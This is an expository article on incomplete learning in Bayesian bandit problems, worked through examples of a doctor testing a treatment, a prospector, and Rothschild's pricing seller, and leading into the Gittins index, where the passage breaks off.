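# Incomplete Learning: Why Optimal Bayesian Agents Stop Experimenting

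## The problem of learning while acting

An agent that reasons correctly from its evidence can rationally stop gathering more before it knows the truth, and it may then stay with an inferior option forever. This is called incomplete learning, and economists and statisticians have studied it mainly in bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose reward distributions are unknown, and it sees only the reward of the arm it chooses. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine.

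In the original example, a doctor treats patients with the same illness one after another. She has enough records to be sure that the standard treatment cures half of them. A new treatment might be much better or much worse, and she can find out only by giving it to patients. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the first statement of this problem to the Yale biostatistician William Thompson, who proposed in 1933 that early results, however few, should guide the treatment of later patients. The mathematician Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. By then it was known to be difficult, and Peter Whittle, a statistician whom Jacko quotes, recalled that it had exhausted Allied analysts during the war.

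Suppose the doctor tries the new treatment on one patient and it fails. She lowers her opinion of it, correctly concludes that a second trial isn't worth the risk, and goes back to the standard treatment. She then gets no more evidence about the new treatment, so if it is in fact better and the first patient was merely unlucky, she will never find out, even though she made no mistake.

### Beliefs, rewards and patience

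A cure counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The doctor believes the new treatment is either good, curing 90% of patients, or bad, curing 10%. Before seeing any evidence, she assigns probability 0.4 to "good" and 0.6 to "bad"; these probabilities are her prior. The new treatment's expected cure rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities she holds after seeing a result. A cure is nine times as likely if the treatment is good as if it is bad, so each cure multiplies the odds in favour of "good" by nine, while each failure divides them by nine. She starts at odds of 2 to 3. One cure takes her to 6 to 1 (a probability of about 0.86), and one failure takes her to 2 to 27 (about 0.07). The standard treatment is a safe arm, which means she already knows its expected reward and learns nothing by choosing it.

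The discount factor δ, where 0 ≤ δ < 1, determines how much she cares about future patients. A reward one period ahead counts δ times as much as the same reward today, a reward two periods ahead δ² times as much, and so on. An agent with δ near 1 is patient.

A myopic, or greedy, policy picks the arm with the highest expected reward in the current period. Here that is the standard treatment, since 0.5 is greater than 0.42. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected discounted reward over all periods under the agent's own prior, so it also accounts for the value of today's result in later choices. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe the tension between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that currently looks best).

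The mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote about this problem in 1956 as the "two-machine problem", gave his name to the equation that defines the optimal policy:

V(μ) = maxₐ { r(μ, a) + δ Σₒ P(o | μ, a) V(μₐₒ) }

Here μ is the agent's current belief, which for the doctor is her probability that the new treatment is good. V(μ) is the total discounted reward she can expect if she starts from that belief and chooses optimally. r(μ, a) is the expected immediate reward of arm a, averaged over the hypotheses, which is 0.42 for the new treatment at her prior. P(o | μ, a) is the probability she assigns to seeing outcome o if she chooses a, and μₐₒ is the posterior she would then hold. The sum is the average value of continuing from tomorrow's belief, which δ discounts because it comes later. Taking the maximum selects the arm with the largest total.

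A myopic agent maximizes only the immediate expected reward r(μ, a) and ignores future rewards. But its choice of arm can affect those rewards by changing its belief μ, which serves as the state in this problem, as physical position does in an ordinary planning problem.

The safe arm never moves it. If the doctor gives the standard treatment, her belief tomorrow is the same μ as today, the equation has the same solution, and the standard treatment is optimal again. One optimal choice of the safe arm can thus turn into lock-in, meaning that the agent chooses one arm forever from some period on. (If the two arms tie exactly she could still switch, but nothing obliges her to.)

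### What one trial is worth

Suppose there are only two patients. If the doctor gives the standard treatment to the first, she learns nothing and gives it to the second as well, so her expected total is 0.5 + 0.5δ.

If she gives the new treatment to the first patient, she sees a cure with probability 0.42. Her expected cure rate for the new treatment then rises to about 0.786, and she uses it again. With probability 0.58 she sees a failure, the expected rate falls to about 0.16, and she returns to the standard treatment at 0.5. Averaged over both outcomes, the second patient's expected cure rate is 0.42 × 0.786 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.62. Her expected total over both patients is 0.42 + 0.62δ.

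With δ = 0.9, trying the new treatment yields a discounted total of 0.978 and the standard treatment yields 0.95, so the Bayes-optimal policy chooses the new treatment while the myopic policy chooses the standard one. With δ = 0.5, the totals are 0.73 and 0.75, and both policies choose the standard treatment. Trying the new treatment lowers the first patient's chance of a cure by 0.08, but the information gained raises the second patient's chance by 0.12. The trial is therefore worthwhile when 0.12δ exceeds 0.08, or when δ is above two thirds.

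Now suppose her colleague at another hospital gives the new treatment to one of his patients and offers to tell her the result for free. She should accept the offer whatever the value of her δ. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let the hypotheses be Hᵢ, the possible results of the experiment Eₖ, and the utility of act j under hypothesis i be uᵢⱼ. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act to cover every possible result, and expects

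maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

An agent that looks first can pick a separate act for each result, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because an agent that sees the experiment's result can still ignore it and pick the same act. The gain from seeing the result is zero only if one act is best after every result. In the doctor's case, a cure and a failure call for different treatments, so the colleague's report is worth 0.12 of a cure.

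Torsell finds forerunners of Good's result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow specify that a "free" observation takes no money or time, forgoes no opportunity, and doesn't affect the events on which the success of any act depends. They also dispute the theorem's premises. In their main example, an agent glances at an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of sixty positions, and can read it only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd, and by the same reasoning it favours "odd" when the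 truth is even. Someone who can bet on either would do better not to look.

The example depends on a contested view of perception, on which a person can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Ahmed and Salow accept that they cannot settle that dispute. It does not arise in a standard bandit problem, where the doctor knows whether the patient recovered. Good's theorem holds there, so an agent has reason to turn down useful information only if getting it means giving something up. In a bandit problem it usually does, because the agent learns about one arm by forgoing the reward from another.

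### Complete, adequate and incomplete learning

Learning is complete if, with probability one, the agent's beliefs converge to certainty about the truth. The first problem called a "two-armed bandit" has this property. Jacko reports that Bradt and coauthors used the term in 1956 for a case in which the agent knows the two success rates but not which arm has which. Suppose one treatment cures 90% of patients and the other cures 10%. Whichever one the doctor gives, the result multiplies her odds by nine in favor of one treatment, and 90% of the time that is the better treatment. With an endless line of patients, her beliefs converge to certainty no matter which treatments she chooses.

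Adequate learning is a weaker requirement. With probability one, the agent learns enough to obtain the true maximum payoff, even if some facts stay unknown. Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures either 10% or 30%. The doctor never tries the new treatment, so she never discovers which figure is right. She loses nothing, since the standard treatment is better in both cases.

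Learning is incomplete if there is a positive probability that the agent never becomes certain of the truth. By this definition, the doctor who ignores a treatment that cures either 10% or 30% of patients has also learned incompletely, but adequately. Incomplete learning is troubling when the agent also settles on an inferior action. The original example, with cure rates of 90% or 10% and a prior of 0.4, is such a case if patients keep arriving.

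If δ = 0.9, using the standard treatment forever yields 0.5 per period and is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Trying the new treatment once and then staying with whichever looks better is worth 0.42 + 9 × 0.62 = 6, so she tries it.

If the first patient is not cured, her odds that the treatment is good drop to 2 to 27. Suppose one more trial would reveal for certain whether it is good. If it is, she gains the difference between 0.9 and 0.5 in every period from now on, worth 4. If it is bad, she loses 0.4 today and goes back to the standard treatment. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss, but the odds against it are 13.5 to 1, so even this perfect trial is not worthwhile. A real trial reveals less and is no better, so she gives the standard treatment to the second patient and to every later one.

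A cure and a failure cancel out in the doctor's odds, so she stops the first time failures outnumber cures by one. If the new treatment is good, this eventually happens with some probability q. Either the treatment fails on the first patient, with probability 0.1, or it cures that patient and failures must then gain one on cures twice, which has probability q². Hence q = 0.1 + 0.9q², which has the solutions 1 and 1/9. The smaller applies because cures outnumber failures on average when the treatment is good. The doctor therefore has a one in nine chance of abandoning the new treatment forever when it is the better one. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild found the same kind of outcome for a seller who experiments with prices.

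### Optimal on average

The doctor can work all this out before she sees her first patient. Her probability of wrongly ending up on the standard treatment is 0.4 × 1/9, or about 4.4%. She could lower it by committing to more trials after a failure, but the gain in the worlds where the treatment is good would be outweighed by the loss in the worlds where it is bad, which are favored at odds of 27 to 2. "Optimal" describes the average over all the worlds she considers possible, weighted by her own probabilities, and doesn't guarantee a good result in the actual one. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about Good's theorem. A free tip on a horse may mislead the person who listens to it, and listening is better only in expectation, judged before she hears the tip.

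Some statisticians would reject the doctor's standard of success. Jacko distinguishes a school descending from Robbins, which ranks identifying the better arm above earning rewards along the way, from schools descending from Donald Berry and John Gittins, which trade learning against earning. The balance depends on the number of remaining patients in Berry's tradition and on the discount factor in Gittins's. By Robbins's standard, a policy that misses the better treatment in one world out of nine has failed. A discounting agent can accept that risk because it values knowledge only for the rewards it brings.

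Whether a doctor discovers that the new treatment is good depends heavily on the prior. A second doctor with the same patients, the same two hypotheses and the same δ, but a prior of 0.05 that the new treatment is good, never tries it, because at odds of 19 to 1 against, even a perfectly revealing trial isn't worthwhile. Beliefs always settle in the long run, and this doctor's settle at 0.05, where they began. If the new treatment is in fact good, the doctor with the prior of 0.4 misses it one time in nine and the doctor with the prior of 0.05 misses it every time, though both follow Bayes-optimal policies.

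## When it is optimal to stop testing an uncertain option

The doctor gave up on the new treatment after one failure because the benefit of even a perfect second trial would have been smaller than the loss from running it. An exact rule for when to stop is easiest to derive in a simpler problem, where a single success removes all uncertainty about the option.

In this constructed example, a prospector chooses each day between working for a known wage s (the safe arm) and panning for gold in a creek (the risky arm). He believes with probability p that the creek is good. A good creek yields a nugget worth 1 with probability h on each day he pans, and a bad creek never yields anything. The wage s is below h, so he would pan every day if he knew the creek was good.

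Economists use this model widely. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) introduced it in continuous time, and *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies a version with separate periods, like the prospector's days.

### The stopping belief

One nugget proves that the creek is good, and the prospector then pans forever and earns h a day on average. He finds a nugget today with probability ph. If he finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers his belief to

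p′ = p(1 − h) / (1 − ph).

If he stops now and works for wages forever, he earns s / (1 − δ) in total. If he pans for one more day, and stops if he finds nothing, he can expect

ph [1 + δh / (1 − δ)] + (1 − ph) δs / (1 − δ).

The first term covers the case where he finds a nugget today and has a creek he knows to be good from tomorrow. The second covers an empty day followed by wages forever. The two plans are equally good when

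ph [1 + δ(h − s) / (1 − δ)] = s.

On the right is the wage he gives up today. On the left is his chance of a nugget, multiplied by what a nugget would bring him, which is 1 today and an extra h − s on every later day. Solving for p gives the stopping belief:

p* = s(1 − δ) / (h[(1 − δ) + δ(h − s)]).

The prospector should pan if his belief is above p* and stop if it is below. When δ = 0, p* equals s/h, the myopic cutoff, where today's expected gold, ph, equals today's wage, s. Any positive δ lowers the cutoff because he also counts how much a nugget would raise his earnings on later days.

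Renault and colleagues derive the same formula in a slightly different way. They set the safe arm's reward to zero and charge the agent a cost for each trial, which corresponds to the prospector's lost wage. They too find the cutoff by making the agent indifferent between taking the safe arm forever and experimenting one last time.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough

Once the prospector's belief is below p*, planning several more days of panning is also worse than stopping. Suppose he plans to pan for ten more days and return to wages if he has found nothing by then. He will reach the tenth day only after nine empty ones, when his belief is even lower than it is today. One more day of panning is not worthwhile at that point, so he would do better to drop the tenth day from the plan. The same reasoning then removes the ninth day, the eighth, and so on back to the first.

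A plan to pan forever has no last day to remove, so the previous argument doesn't apply to it directly. But discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so if panning forever were better than stopping, panning for some large finite number of days would be too, and that argument rules this out. When his belief is above p*, however, one more trial is better than stopping, so stopping cannot be optimal.

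The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the general version of this argument. A stopping problem is monotone if, once a one-step comparison favours stopping, it continues to do so whatever the agent observes next. The one-step rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a fixed last period. The prospector's problem is monotone if we treat finding a nugget as ending the problem, with a payoff equal to the value of a good creek, because he then faces another decision only after an empty day.

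The one-step rule can fail when there is no last period. In one of the chapter's counterexamples, an agent who stops at stage n receives 1/(n + 1), and an agent who never stops receives 2. Waiting one more stage always lowers the reward for stopping, so an agent following the rule stops immediately and receives 1 instead of 2. This can't happen to the prospector because his daily rewards are bounded and he discounts them.

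### Four empty days

Let h = 0.5, s = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, and let the prospector start with a belief of 0.5 that the creek is good. The formula gives p* = 0.02 / 0.185, or about 0.108. Since a good creek yields nothing on half the days, each empty day halves the odds that the creek is good.

| Empty days so far | Belief that the creek is good | Value of wages forever | Value of one more day, then wages if it is empty |
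|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 2 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 2 | 1.91 |

After three empty days, the prospector's belief that the creek is good is about 0.111, and a fourth day is barely worthwhile. After four, it is about 0.059, so he leaves. A good creek has a 1/16 chance of yielding nothing for four days, in which case he abandons it forever. He initially thought the creek was equally likely to be good or bad, so he put the chance of this mistake at 1 in 32. A myopic prospector, whose cutoff is 0.4, would leave if the first day were empty, so he would abandon a good creek half the time.

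He could avoid the mistake by never leaving. He would be certain to find gold in a good creek, but would stay at a bad one forever. At his starting belief, this plan is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while the optimal plan, which allows up to four empty days, is worth about 3.09.

A fifth day of panning would not be worthwhile even if it revealed for certain whether the creek was good. Renault and colleagues derive a second, lower cutoff by assuming the agent knows the arm completely from the next period on, which is the most any trial could teach. With the prospector's numbers this cutoff is 1/16, and after four empty days his belief that the creek is good has fallen below it, to 1/17.

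### Why he never goes back

The prospector learns nothing from a day of working for wages, just as the doctor learns nothing from giving the standard treatment. The prospector's belief therefore stays at 1/17, and he makes the same choice every morning.

He also has no reason to take wages for a while and return to the creek later. Let V be the value of his best plan at his current belief. If that plan includes any worthwhile panning, V is greater than s / (1 − δ), the value of taking wages forever. It follows that working for one day before starting the plan, which is worth s + δV, is worth less than V. At the outset, for example, V is 3.09, and a one-day delay reduces the value to 2.99.

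Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved a general version of this result for arms that yield either a success or a failure. An agent that has optimally chosen the known arm should always choose it again, provided that the weights on successive periods are what they call regular. Their result covers both Bellman's constant discount factor and the case Bradt, Johnson and Karlin studied in 1956, where a fixed number of periods all count equally. Some restriction on the weights is necessary because, if one day's earnings counted for nothing, the prospector might sensibly take wages the day before and then pan on that day, when forgoing wages would not matter. Berry and Fristedt's 1985 monograph has a chapter on the problem, *Two arms, one arm known*.

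The theory also assumes that an arm stays the same while nobody uses it. The underlying argument, which Fryer and Harms (2017) credit to Berry and Fristedt, compares using the risky arm earlier with using it later. Their paper, *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, extends this argument to arms that improve with use and deteriorate with neglect. One example is a student deciding whether to put effort into schoolwork. Skipping today's assignment makes tomorrow's harder, so a student who has given up keeps moving further from the point where trying again would be worthwhile.

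The prospector stays where he stopped, and a change in his circumstances could still bring him back. If the wage fell permanently from 0.2 to below about 0.128, panning would become worthwhile again at a belief of 1/17. (That break-even wage is the creek's Gittins index at this belief.)

Having a partner might not keep a prospector from giving up on the creek either. Heidhues, Rady and Strack find in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that agents who see each other's results stop experimenting at the same belief as an agent working alone. Each would rather leave the next costly trial to someone else. In the version that Renault and colleagues study in a later paper with the same title, two prospectors who took turns at the creek would therefore give up after a total of four days without finding gold. If each could see only whether the other was still panning, they would go on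 for at least as long, since a partner who keeps panning may have found gold.

### When results are only suggestive

A single success seldom proves that an option is good. In the doctor's problem, a bad treatment still cures 10% of patients, so one cure raises her belief that the treatment is good, but later failures can lower it again. Keller and Rady's *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits* analyses a similar problem in continuous time, in which the risky arm pays out at either a high or a low rate.

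The argument against delay still holds, because it relied only on the safe arm providing no information. But looking one step ahead no longer gives the right threshold. Suppose the doctor's δ is 0.9 and she believes the new treatment is good with probability 0.15. She considers trying it once, then keeping it forever after a cure or dropping it forever after a failure. If the treatment is good, this plan gains 0.4 on the first patient and, with probability 0.9, another 0.4 on every later one, for a discounted total of 3.64. If it is bad, the plan loses 0.4 on the first patient and, with probability 0.1, another 0.4 on every later one, for a discounted total of 0.76. Her expected gain is 0.15 × 3.64 − 0.85 × 0.76, or about −0.10, so she should not try the treatment under this plan.

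She doesn't have to commit herself after one cure, though. She can continue until failures first outnumber cures by one, and only then return to the standard treatment. Let T be the number of patients she treats before that happens, and let G and B be the expected values of δᵀ if the treatment is good and if it is bad (with δᵀ counted as zero if she never returns). Adding a discount factor to the earlier equation q = 0.1 + 0.9q² gives G, and swapping its two probabilities gives B:

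G = δ(0.1 + 0.9G²) and B = δ(0.9 + 0.1B²).

The relevant solutions are G ≈ 0.098 and B ≈ 0.880. An advantage of 0.4 per patient is worth 4 if it lasts forever, and returning to the standard treatment after T patients gives up 4δᵀ of that. So the plan gains 4(1 − G), or about 3.61, if the treatment is good, and loses 4(1 − B), or about 0.48, if it is bad. At a belief of 0.15, her expected gain is now about 0.13, so she should try the treatment.

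The plan that commits her after one trial breaks even at a belief of about 0.173, while the plan that lets her change her mind breaks even at about 0.118, her true threshold. Between those two values, a trial is worthwhile only because she can respond to later results as well as to the first.

Sometimes an agent has to look many steps ahead to decide whether to stop. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which an agent pays a small fee for each observation and wants to estimate the average rate of a random event. If the agent looks only one or two steps ahead, it stops at once. But it does better if it takes one observation and then decides whether to stop or continue to the forty-first. The first few observations are not worth their fees alone, but they can be as the start of a longer series.

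When evidence is only suggestive, an agent may also abandon a good option after an early success. The prospector never leaves a creek that has yielded a nugget. The doctor's 1/9 chance of abandoning a good treatment is the sum of a 1/10 chance of doing so after the first patient and a 1/90 chance of doing so after at least one cure.

The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the treatment is bad, failures eventually outnumber cures with probability one, so she cannot stay with it forever.

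With more than two hypotheses, a single probability may not describe the agent's beliefs, so the threshold has to take another form. Clayton and Berry, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits*, consider an agent that is uncertain about the whole distribution of the risky arm's rewards and has a fixed number of periods left. For each state of belief, they find a break-even value, and the agent should try the risky arm if the safe arm yields less than that. Having more periods left never lowers the break-even value. They also prove a "stay-with-a-winner" rule, which says that if the risky arm was the right choice and its reward was high enough, the agent should choose it again. A bad result does not always mean the agent should leave, and the prospector is right to stay after three of them.

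Problems of this kind rarely have a formula as simple as the prospector's. The usual method is backward induction, which solves the last period first and works back to the present. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) notes that this method makes the optimal policy easy to specify, but that the policy can be difficult to compute. With two arms that yield only successes and failures, the agent only needs to track each arm's counts. Jacko shows that computers can find exact solutions to much larger problems than researchers commonly believe.

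## Rothschild's seller with two prices

Unlike the doctor and the prospector, who each knew the value of one option, a shopkeeper setting a price may not know the value of any. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know what share of her customers would buy at each price. Customers come one at a time. She quotes each one a price from a finite set, two in the simplest case, and sees only whether that customer buys. She wants to maximize her expected discounted profit from an endless line of customers.

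Each price is an arm. Every customer offered price i buys with the same probability θᵢ, which the seller doesn't know. A sale earns her a margin mᵢ (the price minus the item's cost) and a refusal earns nothing, so the arm's expected reward is mᵢθᵢ. The higher price has the larger margin but fewer buyers, so the better arm depends on the unknown probabilities. She starts with a prior over the possible pairs of θ₁ and θ₂ and updates it by Bayes' rule after every customer. The analysis is easiest if she treats the two as independent, so that a sale at one price gives her no information about the other. She then needs to track only four numbers, the sales and refusals at each price.

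Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows an optimal policy is certain to end up with complete information about demand. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report his answer that in general she is not. Fishman and Gandal (1992), in *Experimentation in a Duopoly*, point out that she could learn the true state of demand with as high a probability as she liked by experimenting for long enough, but she typically stops sooner because of the cost.

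Rothschild's seller fully accounts for the value of information and can still end up charging the wrong price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) instead attributes this failure to a myopic seller, which would make the result much weaker.

### How she settles on one price

If the two prices are not equally profitable, the seller eventually charges one of them forever, with probability one. Suppose she kept returning to both. She would then observe endless sales and refusals at each price and learn both purchase probabilities. She would become almost certain which price earned more, and by how much. Charging the other would cost her that difference, and she would learn almost nothing from it, so she would stop.

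There is also a positive probability that she settles on the less profitable price. In this constructed example, the margin is $10 at the low price and $20 at the high price, and δ is 0.9. The seller knows that between 80% and 100% of customers will pay the low price, and she considers every figure in that range equally likely. She doesn't know how many will pay the high price, so she considers every figure from 0 to 100% equally likely. Her expected profit per customer is $9 at the low price and $10 at the high price. She starts with the high price because the low price could not earn more than $10 per customer even if everyone paid it.

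Suppose the first three customers to hear the high price all refuse. She now expects one customer in five to pay it, for a profit of $4. To see whether a fourth trial is worthwhile, imagine that it would reveal both purchase probabilities exactly. The low price earns at least $8 whatever happens, so the knowledge would help her only if the high price earned more than that. Averaged over her new beliefs, the excess above $8 comes to

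20 × 0.6⁵ / 5 ≈ $0.31 per customer,

or about $2.80 over all later customers after discounting. Quoting the high price once more would cost her at least $4 today. Even a perfect trial is therefore a bad investment, and no run of bad luck at the low price can change that, because its expected profit can't fall below $8.

Suppose that 60% of customers would pay the high price. It would then earn an average of $12 per customer, more than the low price could. The chance that the first three customers offered the high price all refuse is 0.4³, or 6.4%. So the seller has at least a 6.4% chance of charging the low price forever when the high price is better. The chance may be larger, since she might give up on the high price after fewer refusals or after an early sale.

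Unlike the doctor, the seller has no safe arm, so she can also make the opposite mistake and stay with the high price when the low one is better. Suppose 45% of customers would pay the high price, for an average profit of $9 per customer, and 95% would pay the low price, for an average of $9.50. If the first three customers offered the low price happen to refuse it, she will estimate its average profit at $8.40. She may then return to the high price and keep finding that it earns about $9 per customer. That estimate is correct, and it gives her no reason to try the low price again.

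Fishman and Gandal give Rothschild's own name for this outcome, the "persistence of error".

### Identical sellers, different prices

Economists had usually assumed that a firm learns its demand by trial and error, and Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) quote Robert Clower as an example of this view. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, observe that economists also justify their models of market equilibrium partly by presuming that learning and adjustment have already finished. Rothschild's seller does reach a steady state, but it need not be the one she would choose if she knew her demand.

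Rothschild also wanted to explain why the same product sells at different prices in one market. Two sellers with the same product, kind of customers, prior and δ follow the same optimal policy, but each learns only from her own customers. If each has a probability of 0.2 of settling on the wrong price, both settle on the right one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both settle on the wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the remaining 32% of cases, they charge different prices forever because their early sales differed by chance.

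The more sellers there are, the less likely they are to all settle on the same price. Ten sellers would do so only about 11% of the time. In a large market, about a fifth would permanently charge the wrong price.

Kaplan, Menzio and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Price Dispersion*, found in extensive retail data that stores which are equally expensive on average persistently charge different prices for the same good. They attribute this to price discrimination. Some shoppers value the goods highly and have to buy everything in one store, while others value them less and are willing to buy different items in different stores, and stores earn more by setting prices with both groups in mind. Such differences are therefore consistent with Rothschild's model but are weak evidence for it, since stores that know their demand perfectly could produce them too.

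### A wider choice of prices

Real shops are not limited to two prices. Loertscher and McLennan explain that this limit could matter because, with only a few options, any experiment may have a minimum cost. In the example above, the seller cannot try raising her price by a few cents, so to experiment she has to quote the high price and give up at least $4.

Adding more prices doesn't solve the problem if the seller learns about each one separately. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, studied a discounting agent with any finite number of independent arms, or an infinite sequence of them. They proved that whichever arm an optimal strategy selects at any point has a positive probability of remaining optimal forever, so the seller could keep even the first price she quotes. In 1984 Andrew McLennan showed that learning can also remain incomplete when the seller may choose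 any price in a range.

More realistically, sales at one price give some information about demand at the other, since anyone who would pay the high price would surely pay the low one. But knowing this would not help the seller in the example, because it only rules out cases in which the high price attracts more buyers than the low one, and so makes her less optimistic about the high price.

Like the statisticians who follow Robbins, a seller might reject the goal Rothschild gave her. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) points out that because she faces only one demand curve, she may prefer a policy that finds the best price under every possible curve, even if its average profit is lower. Harrison and colleagues designed two such policies for a seller who knows that one of two demand curves applies. Both are variants of myopic pricing, and their expected loss, compared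 with a seller who knows the right curve, stays below a fixed amount however many customers arrive. Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) studied policies for a seller who knows almost nothing about demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* estimates that these lose about 100 customers' worth of revenue to learning over the first 10,000 customers. These results don't contradict Rothschild, whose seller discounts future profits and so puts little weight on what she would gain from her ten-thousandth customer.

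### Customers who hold out for a lower price

Rothschild's customers buy whenever the item is worth more to them than its price, which is sensible for someone who will never come back. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, consider a seller who recognises a returning buyer.

In a numerical version of their model, an item is worth either $100 or $52 to a buyer each day. The buyer knows the probability λ that he will value it at $100, but the seller does not. She considers all values of λ equally likely and can make one offer a day for two days, with no discounting or production costs.

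Suppose first that a different buyer comes on each of the two days, both with the same λ, as in Loginova and Taylor's version of Rothschild's problem. Charging $52 both times earns $104 for certain. If the seller charges $100 on the first day, she makes a sale half the time. A sale raises her estimate of λ to two thirds, so she charges $100 again. A refusal lowers it to one third, so she drops to $52. This plan earns about $109 on average, so she experiments.

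Now suppose the same buyer comes on both days. On the first day, the item is worth $100 to him and the seller asks $60. If he accepts, he gains $40, but she infers that his λ is probably high and charges $100 the next day, so he gains nothing then. If he refuses, she charges $52 the next day, and he gains $48 with probability λ. He should therefore refuse if 48λ is more than 40, which means λ is above five sixths. As a result, the buyers who most often value the item highly hide this from the seller.

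Loginova and Taylor find that in the equilibrium that is best for the seller, she never sets a first-day price she could learn from. In the worst equilibrium for her, she may even charge less than $52, so that the buyer has no incentive to refuse just to signal that he values the item little. Customers who think ahead make learning harder than it is for Rothschild's seller. His assumption fits a shop with anonymous passing customers, but not an online retailer that tracks individual buyers and adjusts its offers to them.

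Braouezec's *Stochastic Adaptive Dynamics of a Simple Market as a Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandit* models a monopolist whose customers may also respond by changing how likely they are to visit the store. The seller's knowledge of a price can therefore go out of date, unlike in Rothschild's model, where purchase probabilities stay fixed.

### Sellers who watch one another

The 32% figure assumes that neither seller looks at the other's prices. Rothschild asked whether players in the same market would eventually settle on the same arm, according to Brânzei and Peres (2019) in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*. Aoyagi (1998) gave an answer in *Mutual observability and the convergence of actions in a multi-person two-armed bandit*, for players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. If the success probabilities of the two arms differ by a fixed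 margin, all the players settle on the same arm with probability one in any Nash equilibrium (where no player could do better by changing strategy alone).

Roughly, a seller who sees a rival charge $20 year after year can infer that the rival's sales justify the price, which makes it harder for her to keep doubting it. Brânzei and Peres compare the result to Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same prior cannot agree to disagree. They prove a similar result for two players choosing between a risky arm and an arm whose success probability they know, provided that each player cares only about their own reward or the two compete directly.

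Sellers who agree will charge the same price, but it may still be the wrong one. In Brânzei and Peres's model, if the known arm is good enough that a player alone would never try the risky one, there is an equilibrium in which neither player ever tries it, even if it is better.

Rivalry can also make sellers experiment less. Fishman and Gandal show this in a model with two periods and no discounting, in which every customer is willing to pay the same amount. Suppose that amount is $15 with probability 0.6 and $10 otherwise. A monopolist with one customer per period earns $20 over the two periods if she always charges $10. If she charges $15 first, she learns the true amount from the first customer and expects $9 in the first period and $13 in the second. The total is $22, so the experiment is worthwhile.

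A failed experiment costs a seller more when she has a competitor. Fishman and Gandal assume that customers in the second period will buy only from the seller who attracted more customers in the first, as they may when a product is more useful the more people have it. If only one seller tries $15 and customers refuse, she loses her sales in both periods. This risk lowers her expected total from experimenting to $18, below the $20 she would expect if both sellers charged $10. She also does better charging $10 if her rival charges $15, so neither seller experiments, and both keep charging $10 even if everyone would have paid $15.

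Brânzei and Peres also find that direct competitors explore less than a lone player, because an opponent can copy whatever they discover. Fishman and Gandal report that Lones Smith concluded the opposite in 1991, that having many agents makes lasting error less likely. In his model, no agent's payoff depends on what the others do, so a failed experiment does not cause an agent to lose customers to a rival.

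## The Gittins index and settling on the worse option

Rothschild's seller had to track four numbers to choose between two prices. If a doctor has five treatments and her belief about each can be in any of 100 states, she faces 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of beliefs, and the best choice could differ in each. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) explain in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* that the work of solving the whole problem at once grows exponentially with the number of arms.

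In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones showed that the agent can avoid this work. It can give each arm a score, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that arm, and always choose the arm with the highest score. Many researchers had thought the problem hopeless. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) retell Peter Whittle's story about a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if someone had solved the bandit problem. The colleague replied that it is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

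The index also makes it easier to see why an agent can settle on the worse option, because it reduces the decision to comparing a few numbers, most of which don't change.

### Two definitions of the index

Suppose a safe arm gives a known reward λ every period. The Gittins index of an uncertain arm is the value of λ at which a discounting agent is indifferent between the two arms. The agent should try the uncertain arm if λ is very low but not if it is very high. Once λ is high enough to make the safe arm optimal, any higher λ does too, so the optimal choice changes at a single value. The prospector's break-even wage of 0.128 after four empty days at the creek was a Gittins index.

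The second definition is a ratio:

index = max over τ of E[ Σ δᵗ rₜ ] / E[ Σ δᵗ ], with both sums running from t = 0 to τ − 1.

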